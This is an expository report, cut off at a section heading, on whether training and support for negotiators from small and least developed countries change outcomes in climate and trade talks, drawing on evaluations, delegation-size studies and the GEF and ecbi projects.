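# Does capacity-building for underrepresented countries change outcomes in technology governance?

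## What capacity-building for negotiators involves and how its effects are judged

Capacity-building for negotiators is outside support meant to improve a government's own ability to negotiate, make or apply international rules. Donor governments, foundations and international organisations pay for it in climate, trade, health, intellectual property, cyber security and internet governance. They buy plane tickets, courses, legal help and advisers for countries with little influence in the talks. Governments with few staff now face the same problem with artificial intelligence. Funders want to know whether the support changes the rules and whether the country keeps its influence once the money stops, but they seldom do.

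Countries negotiate many international rules line by line, and a country with nobody in the room has no say over the wording. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, counted twelve countries that sent no delegate to at least one of the eight UN climate summits between 2015 and 2023. Jones, Deere-Birkbeck and Woods describe a similar case from trade in *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, their 2010 report for the Commonwealth Secretariat. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) reviewed the trade policies of six Eastern Caribbean members in 2007, St Lucia's minister gave five presentations: one for the region, one for St Lucia and three for neighbours who had not come.

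### How a negotiation works for a small delegation

All countries at a UN negotiation are formally equal. Each may propose wording, argue for it and, because the parties decide by consensus, hold up a decision it cannot accept.

The work begins with the government at home, where officials should settle what the country wants and what it could give up, then send the delegates instructions. In the Commonwealth Secretariat survey, small states had an average of four people at home working full time on trade negotiations. Many negotiators had only vague instructions and relied on their own judgement.

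At the venue, parties submit proposals, and a chair merges them into one text with the disputed wording in square brackets. Working groups then go through the text until no brackets remain. The hardest passages go to small closed meetings, known in the climate talks as "informal informals", which chairs schedule haphazardly. All these groups meet in parallel. At the 2014 climate summit, one observer counted at least 17 simultaneous meetings, excluding the closed ones, and a country with two delegates could follow only two of them. Sessions also run through the night, which suits delegations large enough to work in shifts. Klöck and colleagues put the minimum for full participation at around 15 delegates, which they acknowledge is a rough figure. Over the eight summits, 105 countries, more than half the parties, sent 15 or fewer at least once.

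Small delegations cope by joining negotiating groups, whose member countries agree on positions and speak together. Examples are the African Group and the group of least developed countries (LDCs), which the UN lists as the poorest and most vulnerable. Members pool expertise, gain political weight and can follow meetings for one another. Barbados has an understanding with some Caribbean neighbours and a few other countries, such as Mauritius and Singapore, whose delegates phone when a discussion affects its interests and it has no one in the room.

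The drawback of negotiating as a group is that the members must first negotiate with each other. Their interests differ, so the common position can shrink to the little that everyone accepts, and a group that decides by consensus has to consult its members again whenever the terms under discussion change. One official told the Commonwealth Secretariat researchers that the West African countries rarely met before their sessions in Brussels, accepted things there, and realised once they were home that they should not have.

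The right to block is also less useful than it looks, because many small-state negotiators in the same study feared that a powerful partner would respond by cutting trade or aid. No training course removes that fear. According to the International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024), small states can still gain influence by becoming the recognised expert on one issue or by chairing the talks, a role others may give them because they seem less threatening.

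### Six forms of support

The simplest form of capacity-building is paying for delegates to attend. A UN trust fund pays for two delegates from each eligible developing country to attend the climate summit, and three from each least developed country and small island state. Without this support, many countries could not attend some of the meetings. Klöck and colleagues estimate that the fund would have to at least quadruple its support to bring these countries' delegations anywhere near 15 people, which they think is very unlikely.

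Short courses last from a day to about three months. Ravier (2009), a former deputy director-general of the WTO, describes the organization's short courses in *The Evaluation of Technical Assistance Under the Aegis of International Organizations*. In the negotiation-skills courses, officials simulate a round of trade talks, with some playing the rich countries. The European Capacity Building Initiative, which began in 2005, offered comparable training to climate negotiators. IIED's *Workshops that build climate negotiators' capacity* covers its regional workshops.

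A fellowship gives a named official a temporary place, usually with training, funded travel and a mentor. During real sessions, an experienced negotiator can explain who wants what and why a phrase matters. How much the country benefits depends heavily on whether the fellow stays in a relevant post.

Expert support during a negotiation works differently, because the expert does part of the delegate's work. The Legal Response Initiative, a charity that gives free legal advice to developing countries in the climate talks, kept liaison officers at every session. Delegates took their questions to an officer, who wrote them up as legal queries and sent them to a team at a law firm in London. The team found a specialist in a convenient time zone. Countries put some of the answers, written as treaty language, straight into their submissions.

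Secondments and embedded advisers place a person inside an institution for months or years. A secondment posts an official to another organisation while the home employer keeps the job open. An embedded adviser is an outside expert whom a donor pays to work in a ministry or regional body. The EU and the United States have placed consultants in developing countries' trade ministries, some with a formal role on the negotiating team. Critics see a conflict of interest when the donor is also the other party in the talks. The Commonwealth Secretariat study therefore recommends providing such support through third parties with no stake in the talks.

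The last form is the permanent shared service, an office that serves many countries that could not afford one alone. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law gives developing countries legal advice and representation at subsidised rates, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *How can small and resource-constrained missions be supported to participate meaningfully*. The Eastern Caribbean states also share a technical mission in Geneva, though it relies heavily on donors.

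These forms differ in whether local staff have the skills once the help ends. Expert support and embedded advice can be pure technical assistance, in which an outsider supplies the service whether or not local staff learn to do it. Courses and fellowships do train local staff, but those staff then move on. Mauritius has kept a core team of about ten trade negotiators through a decade of changing governments, and much of its standing in Geneva comes from that team. Ghana's core team had five people and was often reshuffled, and one of its negotiators complained that postings end just as people get on top of the issues. CUTS International's *Trade Related Technical Assistance* (2023) offers a growing WTO agenda, staff turnover and weak institutional memory as tentative reasons why donors, after so many years, still provide mostly training and analytical and legal support.

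### A ladder of results

"Influence" is too vague a term for comparing programmes, so the ladder below divides it into six rungs. Each rung has a fictional example of a delegate from a small state negotiating over cleaner fuel for ships.

| Rung | Invented delegate | Where an evaluator could look |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attends | Adu flies in on a funded ticket, listens to the plenary and flies home. | List of participants |
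| 2. Speaks | Bello reads out a statement about small ports. Nobody takes it up. | Meeting records |
| 3. Tables text | Cruz submits a paragraph giving small ports three extra years to comply. | Submissions |
| 4. Gets text adopted | Diallo's paragraph on small ports survives into the final treaty. | Final treaty, set against the submission |
| 5. Applies it at home | Eti's ministry writes the extra years into national port regulations. | National law and budgets |
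| 6. Does so again without support | Fono's grant ended three years ago. Fono's successor wins a clause in the next round and the ministry applies it. | Later rounds, after the grant's end date |

Adu and Bello are cases of token presence because they took part but nothing changed on the agenda, in the text or in later decisions. Only Fono's country has durable influence, an effect that it can repeat after outside support ends. The ladder misses some successes. When a delegate persuades others to drop a harmful clause, there is no text to show it, and a delegate who gets a topic onto the agenda may see no clause for years. A high profile does not guarantee a result either. A senior diplomat told Commonwealth Secretariat researchers that even the tiniest state can win a debate at the WTO, which is not the same as winning a negotiation.

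Practitioners have also devised their own scales for judging this work. The Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN) ran a programme for climate negotiators from 2011 with British government money. *Supporting international climate negotiators* (Hamza-Goodacre, Jefford and Simister, 2013) describes how CDKN staff scored it. They wrote 53 "progress markers", sorted them into changes they would "expect", "like" or "love" to see, and looked for evidence of each. For influence over the talks, they dropped "expect" because they expected none, and added a top level, "Mount Everest", for outcomes such as an agreement that the poorest countries support.

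The staff found change in 33 of the 53 markers. Some of these concerned influence, but none of those were at the Everest level. Progress did not happen in order, since wording that reflected a group's interests appeared in final decisions at the same time as basic gains in knowledge. A country can evidently reach rung four, perhaps with an adviser's draft, before it has climbed the lower rungs alone. The marker closest to rung six, that countries develop their own ability to support their negotiators, was in one of the two areas where the staff saw least change.

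### Why the effects are hard to measure

The effect of capacity-building on a treaty is hard to judge because the negotiation happens once, with every country inside it, so nobody can observe the text that would have emerged without the programme. Evaluators could compare countries that received support with those that did not, but the keenest countries are the ones that seek it. Hamza-Goodacre and colleagues describe CDKN's projects as demand-led, which is sensible aid practice but makes their effects harder to measure, because a government that asks for a legal adviser probably already cares about the talks and might have done better anyway. OECD's *Trade-Related Assistance* (2008), a summary of evaluations from nine agencies and joint programmes, treats political will as a precondition of success, so a good result may owe as much to political will as to the support.

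Participant satisfaction ratings are the most plentiful data on training but the least informative. The WTO counts a training event as successful if at least 80% of participants call it "successful" or "very successful". In 2007, 98% did, the same as in the two previous years, and 93% of the people delivering the events agreed. Scores this high make it hard to distinguish good courses from mediocre ones, and they don't show whether trainees go on to attend negotiations. Ravier adds that the choice of trainees looks ad hoc in many countries. The WTO's reviewers could claim only that the negotiation-skills courses had "potential" for lasting impact, since most participants came from ministries that handle trade talks.

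Several donors usually help the same country at once. The LDC Group's chair may have a legal adviser from one donor, travel money from another and delegates trained by a third. CDKN's *Supporting negotiators* (2013), a review of such projects, includes the African Development Bank and the African Union among the providers. CUTS International reports that no data set covers all donors, which rules out a full assessment of trade support. The OECD summary recommends joint evaluations, which help show what all the donors achieved together but not which donor's money mattered.

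Bargaining is also confidential, and the closed meetings where delegates trade concessions leave few records. The person who knows best what a delegation gained is often an adviser whose contract depends on those gains. Donor governments also embarrass both themselves and the recipient country when they claim credit for its success. CDKN's staff checked suppliers' reports against press coverage and accounts from recipients, other negotiators, donors and campaign groups, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

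Timing also makes the effects hard to judge, because rungs five and six generally come after the final report to the donor. CDKN's staff published their first scores in 2013, two years before the climate agreement its supporters hoped to influence was due. The WTO's Doha Round, the subject of much of that training, opened in 2001 and was still unfinished when Ravier wrote in 2009.

### What contribution analysis and process tracing can show

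Evaluators distinguish attribution, the claim that a programme caused a result, from contribution, the claim that it was plausibly one cause among several. Most evaluations of support for negotiators can only try to show contribution, and there are two main methods for doing so.

John Mayne sets out the first approach in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008). The evaluator writes down the steps by which the programme should work, the assumptions behind each step, and the other factors that could produce the same result. The evaluator then gathers existing evidence, collects more on the weakest steps, and revises the account. It is reasonable to claim that the programme contributed if its staff did what they planned, the expected results followed in order, and the other factors either mattered little or are credited for their part.

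Mayne separates results that a programme controls, results that it influences directly and results that it influences only indirectly. For a negotiation course, these would be the teaching, the graduate's submission and the adopted clause. The simplest version of his analysis covers only the first kind. He gives vaccination as an example where this is enough, because earlier research has shown that vaccinated people become immune, so evaluators need only count injections. No research has shown a comparable effect for negotiation courses, so evaluators cannot infer influence from the number of officials trained.

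The second method, process tracing, is more detailed. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, divide the causal chain into episodes and ask, for each, who did what and why that should have led the next person to act. They then work out what traces each step would have left and look for them. If a trace is missing, they change the account. Their example is a World Bank report that may have shaped one country's reforms. They began with a timeline of protests, speeches, parliamentary decisions and publications. It included a local think tank that had reached similar conclusions, which was an obvious rival explanation. According to *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, both methods weigh such rival explanations within a single case.

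Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* combines the two methods using Bayesian probability, a rule for revising a belief as evidence arrives. In an invented example, an evaluator starts 50% confident that a legal adviser's help shaped a clause, then finds an unusual phrase from the adviser's memo in the final treaty. The example assumes a 60% chance of finding the phrase if the help mattered and a 5% chance if it did not. The evaluator's confidence therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 92%. If the only evidence were instead a very positive participant survey, 98% likely if the help mattered and 95% likely if it did not, confidence would rise only to about 51%.

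The 92% expresses how sure the evaluator is that the help had some effect, whether large or slight. Raimondo likewise writes in *Process Tracing* that the method addresses how, why and under what conditions an intervention worked, rather than how much impact it had. It is also expensive, so Beach and Raimondo advise tracing only one or a few episodes. The choice of episode therefore matters, because an evaluator who traces only the clauses that made it into a treaty can learn how support works when it succeeds, but not how often it fails.

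## Delegation size, experience and influence in the climate talks

Statistical studies cover many countries, so they can include the failures that process tracing tends to miss. The climate talks suit such studies well because the UN publishes lists of the people each country sends. Researchers have used these lists to test whether countries with more delegates, or more experienced ones, get more of what they want. Extra delegates seem to add little once researchers control for a country's wealth. Experience seems more likely to help, but the evidence for it is thinner.

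### Scoring success

Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*, scored 56 countries by how close the talks came to what each of them wanted. In interviews in 2009 and 2010, delegates gave their country's position on eight issues, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. On who should pay for adapting to climate change, for instance, 0 meant voluntary payments by private companies and 100 meant compulsory payments of about $100 billion a year by industrialised countries. Weiler then placed the Cancún Agreements, which governments reached in December 2010, on the same scales. A country's score on each issue is:

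100 × (1 − distance between its position and the outcome / greatest possible distance)

In a made-up example, an island state negotiates two issues. On adaptation finance, it starts at 90 and the talks end at 60. The greatest possible distance from that outcome is 60, for a country at 0, so the island scores 100 × (1 − 30/60) = 50. On carbon markets, it starts at 45 and the talks end at 50, so it scores 100 × (1 − 5/50) = 90.

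A country may not mind losing on an issue it cares little about, so Weiler also weighted the issues. He used published summaries of the talks to work out what share of a country's statements concerned each issue. Small countries spoke rarely, so half of each weight came from statements by their main negotiating group. For the overall score, he squared the score on each issue, multiplied the square by the issue's weight, added up the results and took the square root. If the island's weights were 80% for finance and 20% for markets, its overall score would be √(0.8 × 50² + 0.2 × 90²), or about 60. If the weights were reversed, it would be about 84.

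The score measures how close the outcome is to a country's position, and the two can be close without the country having influenced the talks. The island could have scored its 90 on carbon markets even though its delegate, Adu, only listened, because the talks happened to end near its position. Weiler accepts that luck plays a part but thinks a country is unlikely to be lucky on issue after issue. That is fair for a country whose positions are scattered, but a country with a middle position on every issue will end up near most compromises even if it never speaks.

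### What went with success

Weiler then ran regressions, which estimate how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. These are the estimates from his first model, in points on the 100-point scale for a single issue:

| Factor | Estimated effect on a country's score |
|---|---|
| Power (total GDP) | More than 30 points between the smallest and largest economies |
| Vulnerability to climate change | About 16 points between the least and most vulnerable countries |
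| Extremity of position | Minus 0.9 for each point away from the average position |
| Share of global emissions | Minus 0.8 for each percentage point |
| Delegation size | Plus 0.01 for each delegate, which is indistinguishable from zero |

New Zealand scored highest, at 95, and the rest of the top ten were Japan and European parties. Among the LDCs, Ethiopia scored 63, Togo 12 and Comoros 0. Vulnerable countries did better than their wealth would predict, perhaps because others found it hard to ignore them, but this only partly made up for their lack of power. Kiribati scored 27 and Micronesia 16. The vulnerability index is a crude measure for this purpose, since it rates Germany as more vulnerable than China.

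Weiler calls the result for extreme positions probably his strongest finding, but it may come partly from how success is measured. A consensus text tends to land near the middle, so a country far from the average position will usually be far from the text too, however well its delegates negotiate. A government may also exaggerate its opening demand, and then it will score low even if it gets what it really wanted.

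The United States scored only 15, partly because it took extreme positions. It preferred voluntary climate finance, but at Cancún developed countries jointly promised to mobilise $100 billion a year from 2020. The promise did not bind the United States to any particular share. On the ladder of results, the United States lost at rung four, the text, but could still avoid most of the cost at rung five.

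Delegation size became statistically significant only when Weiler left GDP out of the model, and he concluded that size had been a proxy for wealth. The margin of error is also fairly narrow. On his figures, ten extra delegates would plausibly add less than two points.

This result weakens the case for funding delegates' travel, but it does not settle the matter. The delegations in the sample averaged 43 people and none had fewer than five, whereas the UN's trust fund pays for two or three. Weiler also fitted a straight line, which assumes that the third delegate adds as much influence as the hundredth. If the first few matter most, because a country needs them to follow the talks at all, a line fitted to mostly large delegations could easily miss their effect. Delegation size and national wealth are also so closely correlated that 56 countries are not many for separating their effects.

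One of Weiler's results is directly relevant to training. He asked delegates how often they used various tactics, and separately analysed friendly ones, such as proposing a solution in the common interest or trading concessions. Countries whose delegates used friendly tactics more often tended to score higher on issues that took up more than 70% of their statements. A typical issue took up about 17%, so the finding rests on few cases, but it fits the advice that a small country should concentrate on one subject.

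### Why some countries send more people

If wealth or interest determines how many people a country sends, a link between delegation size and success may not be evidence of what an extra delegate achieves. Kaya and Schofield (2020), in *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?*, studied the summits from 1995 to 2015 and found that delegation size depended on a country's resources and its stake in fossil fuels. Countries with carbon-intensive economies or oil to export sent more people. There was only limited evidence that countries vulnerable to climate change did. Countries farther from the venue reliably sent fewer.

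The link with wealth has since weakened. *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations* (Martinez, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that richer income groups sent larger delegations on average at every summit from 2000 to 2009. At the Paris summit in 2015, the low-income and lower-middle-income groups had the largest. Sub-Saharan African countries accounted for 8 of the 50 largest delegations on average in 2000–2014 and 21 in 2015–2018. Klöck and colleagues still found a modest correlation between delegation size and income over the summits from 2015 to 2023 (0.38, where 1 is a perfect match in rank) and a stronger one with population (0.52). There are exceptions, such as Tuvalu, which has about 11,000 people and sent an average of 26 delegates.

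The trend was still visible at COP31, the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya. In the provisional figures from Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026), Nigeria registered 1,506 people, Uganda 627 and the United Kingdom 255. The United States sent nobody, while North Korea registered two people, Eritrea and Nicaragua three each, and Trinidad and Tobago four.

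Few people in the largest delegations can be negotiating. Guinea sent 398 people to Paris in 2015 and two to the technical session that followed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, counted 3,292 party delegates at the June 2025 technical session in Bonn. Carbon Brief's total for COP31 was more than 34,000, including the "overflow" places that governments can hand out. In a presentation, ecbi, the European Capacity Building Initiative, asked whether 15 negotiators need about 175 others with them. Presidents and ministers bring staff, and some delegations include people from companies and campaign groups. Martinez and colleagues could not rule out that campaigners account for part of the growth in poorer countries' delegations, because the UN had cut places for NGOs.

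Headcounts are therefore a noisy measure of negotiating strength, and this kind of noise usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. This is another reason for caution about Weiler's result for delegation size.

Martinez and colleagues describe the growth as a natural experiment, since these countries should now be getting more if size matters. But a government that sends 200 people may also have started to care more about the talks. Researchers would do better to look for changes in size that have nothing to do with interest, such as those caused by a summit's location. *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP27?* (McSweeney, 2022) reported that African countries registered record numbers of delegates when the 2022 summit was in Egypt. But the host also presides over the talks, which could help its neighbours in other ways.

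Changes in the trust fund's rules may offer a cleaner test. In 2009 the fund began paying for three delegates per LDC at each summit instead of two. Researchers could compare how often LDCs spoke or submitted text before and after the change, using countries that still had two funded places as a control group. This would also be closer to the decision a funder faces, which is whether to add one delegate to a small delegation.

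### Proposals to cap delegations

Governments have begun to discuss limiting the size of delegations. A negotiating text published in June 2025 by the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, would have invited parties to consider limiting their delegations, particularly the overflow places. One idea was a cap of 200 people, according to Reccessary, but the talks ended without agreement on many concrete proposals. When governments discussed the organisation of the meetings again in June 2026, the chair's draft conclusions, in UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), stressed openness and inclusiveness.

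A cap of 200 delegates would not directly help a country that sends three, and it would shrink the delegations of Nigeria and Uganda. If most of the people cut are not negotiators, those countries would lose little in the negotiations but might be less visible outside them. Klöck and colleagues see an indirect benefit, because smaller delegations should mean fewer parallel meetings, and a country would then need fewer people to keep up. They doubt that a cap is politically possible for now and would start by shortening the agenda and moving some technical meetings online.

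### Experience in place of numbers

A country that cannot send many people might compensate by choosing them well. Klöck and Castro (2022), in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, studied 112 countries with populations of 11 million or less, using the participant lists from 54 meetings between 1995 and 2019. These countries sent an average of 12 government delegates to a summit and four to a technical session. On average, 27 of the 112 missed each technical session. Klöck and Castro examined whether countries compensated by bringing outside experts, sending experienced delegates or sending the same people again.

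Experts from NGOs, think tanks and universities were most common in delegations from least developed countries and small island states, particularly those with around ten government delegates. In delegations from industrialised countries, their average share never rose above about 10%. But many tiny delegations had no outside experts, so there was no clear overall link with delegation size. These counts may also be misleading, because an adviser to a negotiating group often gets a badge from the country that chairs it.

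Klöck and Castro measured each delegation's experience by counting how many earlier meetings its most senior quarter had attended. The people who had been to almost every meeting since 1995 belonged to delegations of only a handful. But experience also varied most among the smallest delegations, because a two-person team can lose nearly all its experience when one member retires. Average experience rose with delegation size up to about ten delegates and then fell.

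The clearest pattern was that, at the summits, the smallest delegations from developing countries had the highest share of members who had also attended the previous meeting. This is partly arithmetic. If a delegation keeps its three negotiators and adds 27 newcomers, its share of returning members drops from 100% to 10%, although nobody has left. The pattern alone therefore does not show that small countries deliberately keep their teams together, though some do. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands have spent heavily on sending the same negotiators to every session. Mauritius averaged four delegates at summits and one at technical sessions, and did not miss any of the 54 meetings.

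Klöck and Castro did not measure influence. Their evidence that experience increases it comes from individual cases, such as Saudi Arabia, whose long-serving and skilful lead negotiator helped give the country disproportionate weight in the talks. Saudi Arabia also has a great deal of oil, so its case is a poor guide to what an experienced negotiator could achieve for a country like Tuvalu.

The newest work tries to fill part of this gap by recording what delegates do at the talks. In *Who participates in UN Climate Negotiations?*, Tarlea, Castro and colleagues build an index of how active each country was between 1995 and 2023, based on spoken interventions, written submissions, leadership roles and press briefings. So far they only hypothesize that larger delegations are more active and that experienced negotiators who keep coming back make small delegations more visible. The index covers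 rungs two and three of the ladder, speaking and tabling text. *Behind Success or Failure* introduces another new dataset, which lists individual attendees at 32 years of annual meetings, so researchers can follow people from one summit to the next.

### What delegates do between meetings

Participant lists don't show how delegates spend the rest of the year. For *A study of LDC capacity at the UNFCCC* (2016), Andrei, Tenzing and colleagues questioned officials from 24 of the 48 LDCs in 2015, through 18 interviews and 14 online questionnaires. Fifty-six per cent of the respondents spent half their working time or less on climate change, and some of them counted domestic climate work as well as the talks. Seventy per cent said their government paid for less than a quarter of the delegation. About 70 per cent had delegations of three or fewer at the technical sessions.

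Before a summit, the ministry in charge typically calls a meeting to settle the national position, and may consult NGOs and businesses. Preparation for the technical sessions is less organised. Some countries do not have enough people to cover every subject, and on the subjects they cannot cover, the negotiating group's position can automatically become the national one. Officials from countries that had chaired a group said that organising the common position could take precedence over their own country's position. This is a hidden drawback of the group system, and it makes scores like Weiler's harder to interpret, because a small state's declared position may really be its group's.

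Officials mostly said that reporting home worked well. Twenty-five agreed that results reached the relevant ministries in good time. But Andrei and colleagues worded all such statements positively, and many respondents were responsible for the reporting. Across all the statements, officials agreed 84% of the time in face-to-face interviews and only 61% of the time online. Their free comments were less positive. One official, from a directorate with fewer than ten staff, said, "Sometimes I feel that most ministries do not take us seriously." After a technical session, reporting often falls entirely on the one or two people who went.

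Some governments rotate their delegates, either to spread the experience or to reward staff with a trip. Most of the officials interviewed preferred a stable core team, because newcomers take up time and the team loses contacts and knowledge of the negotiating points when people change. Andrei and colleagues recommend long-term bursaries that would pay for selected delegates to attend every session. This would build experience more directly than paying for one-off trips.

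## Training climate negotiators from the least developed countries

Several donors pay to train negotiators from the least developed countries (LDCs) and to bring them back to the talks. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, financed a project for LDC negotiators from 2014 to 2020, which the UN Environment Programme and the UN Development Programme ran. Governments agreed in 2001 that the LDCs needed training in negotiation, but by 2011 most of the money in the climate fund for LDCs had gone into national plans for adapting to climate change.

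### The GEF project's three components

According to Cavalheiro's *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP/UNDP/GEF Project* (2022), the project spent about $3.9 million of GEF money, which paid for three components and about $0.26 million of management and monitoring. UNEP and UNDP also reported $21.2 million of "co-financing", but most of that was the value of a separate programme that prepared countries to use the Green Climate Fund.

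| Component | GEF money spent | What the project delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators' skills | $1.68 million | Seven courses and seminars, ten guides and papers, a confidential long-term strategy for the LDC Group |
| National systems for climate information | $1.42 million | Support for 17 countries, four manuals |
| Sharing knowledge | $0.54 million | French versions of four publications, support for websites |

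The project reported training 236 negotiators, 137 in person and 99 online, against a target of 144. Cavalheiro's results table lists the 99 as having "signed up" for the online courses, so some may not have finished them. The table also appears to count the same 99 people towards a second target, for technical staff using online courses.

The UN's training institute, UNITAR, taught one of the first courses in Bangkok in July 2015. It trained "emerging" negotiators in separate English-speaking and French-speaking groups. The timetable in UNITAR's *Climate Change Negotiation Skills* gave each group two and a half days, plus a half-day for both groups together. The trainees learned how the climate convention works, how to agree a national position with other ministries, and how to lobby and break a deadlock. They then simulated a negotiation and did an exercise on the climate pledges that governments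 were preparing for the Paris summit.

All 28 trainees rated their understanding higher at the end than at the start, and all would have recommended the course. But only about four in ten of the English speakers agreed that the information was new to them. Like the WTO's satisfaction scores, these answers do not measure what the trainees did later. One French-speaking trainee suggested inviting the group to the Paris summit as a better test of whether they had learned the process.

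The second component gave 17 countries about $30,000 each, mainly to set up systems for managing climate information and coordinating their work on the talks. Problems with this component were the main reason the project needed four extensions. One interviewee told Cavalheiro that it had never been clear what these small agreements should deliver. In one country, the official responsible could not go home because of bombing. As time ran out, the managers pressed for a result from every country, possibly at the expense of quality, and another interviewee called the project "not very impactful". The grants helped most where a country could add them to a project already under way.

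### How the project got a "satisfactory" rating

Cavalheiro, a consultant who had been on the Portuguese and EU delegations at the climate talks, read the project's documents and interviewed 14 people online about a year after the project closed. Six of them had worked on it for UNEP or UNDP, and three came from its partners, UNITAR and the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a research organisation that has long supported the LDC Group. Cavalheiro counted only three as beneficiaries, two former chairs of the LDC Group and its gender coordinator. One of the chairs, Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, had also taught the Bangkok course. Cavalheiro had invited more beneficiaries, but few replied.

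Nobody compared the trainees with LDC delegates who had not taken the courses. The project had also set no targets for its intended outcomes, such as stronger negotiating capacity, so Cavalheiro had to judge them from the interviews and the history of the talks. UNEP and UNDP did not supply a final report or consolidated accounts for the whole project.

The project was rated "satisfactory" overall and "moderately unsatisfactory" for financial management. Some of the individual judgements were generous. The first outcome was that the LDCs could take part effectively in the talks and that their negotiators could work out their own positions. Cavalheiro found the second part partly achieved at best, but counted the whole outcome as achieved because the project had concentrated on the group. The project's financial sustainability was rated "likely" because donors were still paying. The top rung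 of the ladder of results is what a country can do after donors stop paying, so by that standard continued dependence on them should lower the score.

### A stronger group on weak national foundations

Cavalheiro's main finding is that the LDC Group had become better at negotiating, but that this improvement "is not rooted in the corresponding increase of capacity at national level". A few countries had built strong institutions, and some of their negotiators took leading roles in the group. Results elsewhere were mixed, and many members' ministries remained weak.

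Senior negotiators mostly set the group's positions by discussing what they saw as its strategic interests and agreeing on a common line. Member governments did not usually decide what they each wanted first and then bargain their way to a joint position. Some interviewees said that certain positions were clearly set from the top down.

This matters most when a member's interests differ from the group's. For example, delegates from an LDC that hopes to export natural gas may back a group demand for steep emission cuts that nobody in their capital has examined. The ministry that must later apply the decision also has less reason to care about it, because it took no part in shaping it. In terms of the ladder, the group can get text adopted even though many of its members could not propose a paragraph on their own.

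There is still a good case for concentrating on the group. A handful of experienced people can serve more than 40 countries, and Cavalheiro thinks this protects the results from political instability in any one of them. The budget also suited the group better, since splitting all the project's GEF money among national institutions in 48 countries would have given each country about $80,000.

The weakness of the pooled approach is that it relies on a few people and on donors. Several interviewees worried about staff turnover in their home countries, although one saw it slowing and said the same people were still there six years later. The group created a body of "Elders" to pass on what they know to newcomers. Members were still debating whether to set up a permanent secretariat or keep relying on support for the chair's team, which changes with the chair.

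Most of the interviewees also said that nobody could credit the group's progress to this project alone. IIED, UNITAR and the research institute Climate Analytics had all supported the group before the project, and some of this support continued afterwards with other donors' money. Cavalheiro considers this the best evidence of the project's efficiency because it shows how well the work fitted with other programmes. It may well show good coordination, but judging efficiency requires knowing which results the $3.9 million produced.

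Cavalheiro concluded that the group still needed support because LDC governments could not be expected to pay the full cost of taking part. The list of LDC needs still included training for negotiators when governments updated it in 2018. One interviewee complained that the UN trust fund often spends travel money on officials who do not negotiate.

### The 1.5°C goal in Paris

The best evidence that the LDC Group can influence a treaty comes from the Paris summit of December 2015. The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. One interviewee told Cavalheiro that the LDC Group had played a pivotal role in getting 1.5°C into the text.

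Cavalheiro also cites the High Ambition Coalition, an alliance of rich and poor countries that went public on 9 December, three days before countries adopted the agreement. By supporting it, the LDCs distanced themselves from the G77 and China, the much larger bloc of developing countries they belong to. Cavalheiro sees this as evidence that the LDCs understood the science and knew that only deep global emissions cuts could protect them.

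The dates make it hard to give the GEF project much of the credit. The same interviewee said that the LDC Group had championed ambitious action since 2009, five years before the project began. Small island states campaigned for a 1.5°C limit at the 2009 Copenhagen summit, and governments agreed to consider it in the Cancún Agreements of 2010. The Bangkok course took place less than five months before Paris. The project therefore cannot have given the group its position, although it may have helped the group defend it.

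Other explanations are at least as plausible. The small island states had also campaigned hard for the clause. The High Ambition Coalition included the European Union and the United States, whose support counts for far more than that of the LDCs alone. Vulnerable countries have reason to demand a lower limit however well trained their delegates are, and Weiler's scores suggest that other countries may find them hard to ignore. The LDC group also had other donors.

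The inclusion of 1.5°C in the final text is therefore weak evidence that the project worked, since it could easily have been there without the training. The project supported some of the group's meetings and published a paper on the legal form of the Paris outcome. A process-tracing study could check whether arguments from that paper or those meetings turned up in the group's submissions, and whether delegates who had opposed 1.5°C remembered the LDCs persuading them. Cavalheiro relied instead on interviewees' opinions and a general reading of the negotiating history.

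The adoption of the 1.5°C goal was a gain for the LDCs, whoever deserves the credit. But governments have since pledged less than the agreement calls for, as Cavalheiro notes, and the goal's effect depends on what much larger economies do.

### ecbi's repeated training

The European Capacity Building Initiative (ecbi) relies more on repetition than the GEF project, whose courses took place in 2015 and 2016. ecbi has worked with negotiators since 2005. In 2008/2009 it had two branches, a fellowship programme for senior people and a workshop programme. ecbi's *Latest publications* mentions a 2019 colloquium for 23 senior negotiators, held just before a seminar in Oxford. A central aim of ecbi is to build trust among developing-country negotiators and between them and their European counterparts. That trust may matter most in the closed meetings.

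The training branch, which IIED led, is for less experienced delegates. *ecbi Training and Support Project for developing countries in the UNFCCC* (Scheller, 2022) describes this training under a German grant of €1.94 million from 2015 to 2020. It began with regional workshops, which a local organisation arranged and former trainees mostly taught. Delegates practised making arguments and planning a negotiating strategy, and officials from finance and planning ministries could join them. Just before each summit, a second workshop briefed delegates on the agenda and the positions of their own group and other countries. Many would otherwise have had little time to prepare.

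Selected junior negotiators, recommended by senior negotiators, could also receive a bursary to build expertise in one subject of the talks. In return, they wrote reports on the sessions for colleagues in their region. IIED also commissioned policy briefs, ideally from an international expert and a co-author from the region, so that the co-author learned by writing.

This sequence has an advantage over a single course because delegates can soon use what they learn and return with questions. The bursaries also encouraged the specialisation that small states need. IIED's workshops keep the same basic form. *Training women to influence high-stakes international climate talks* (IIED, 2026) describes three-day regional events where experienced LDC negotiators help design and teach the course and participants hold a mock UN negotiation.

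The ecbi training and the GEF project overlapped for several years, and IIED worked on both. Both served LDC negotiators, so the same delegate could have attended a GEF course in Bangkok and an ecbi workshop and appeared in both sets of results.

### What ecbi's evaluators found

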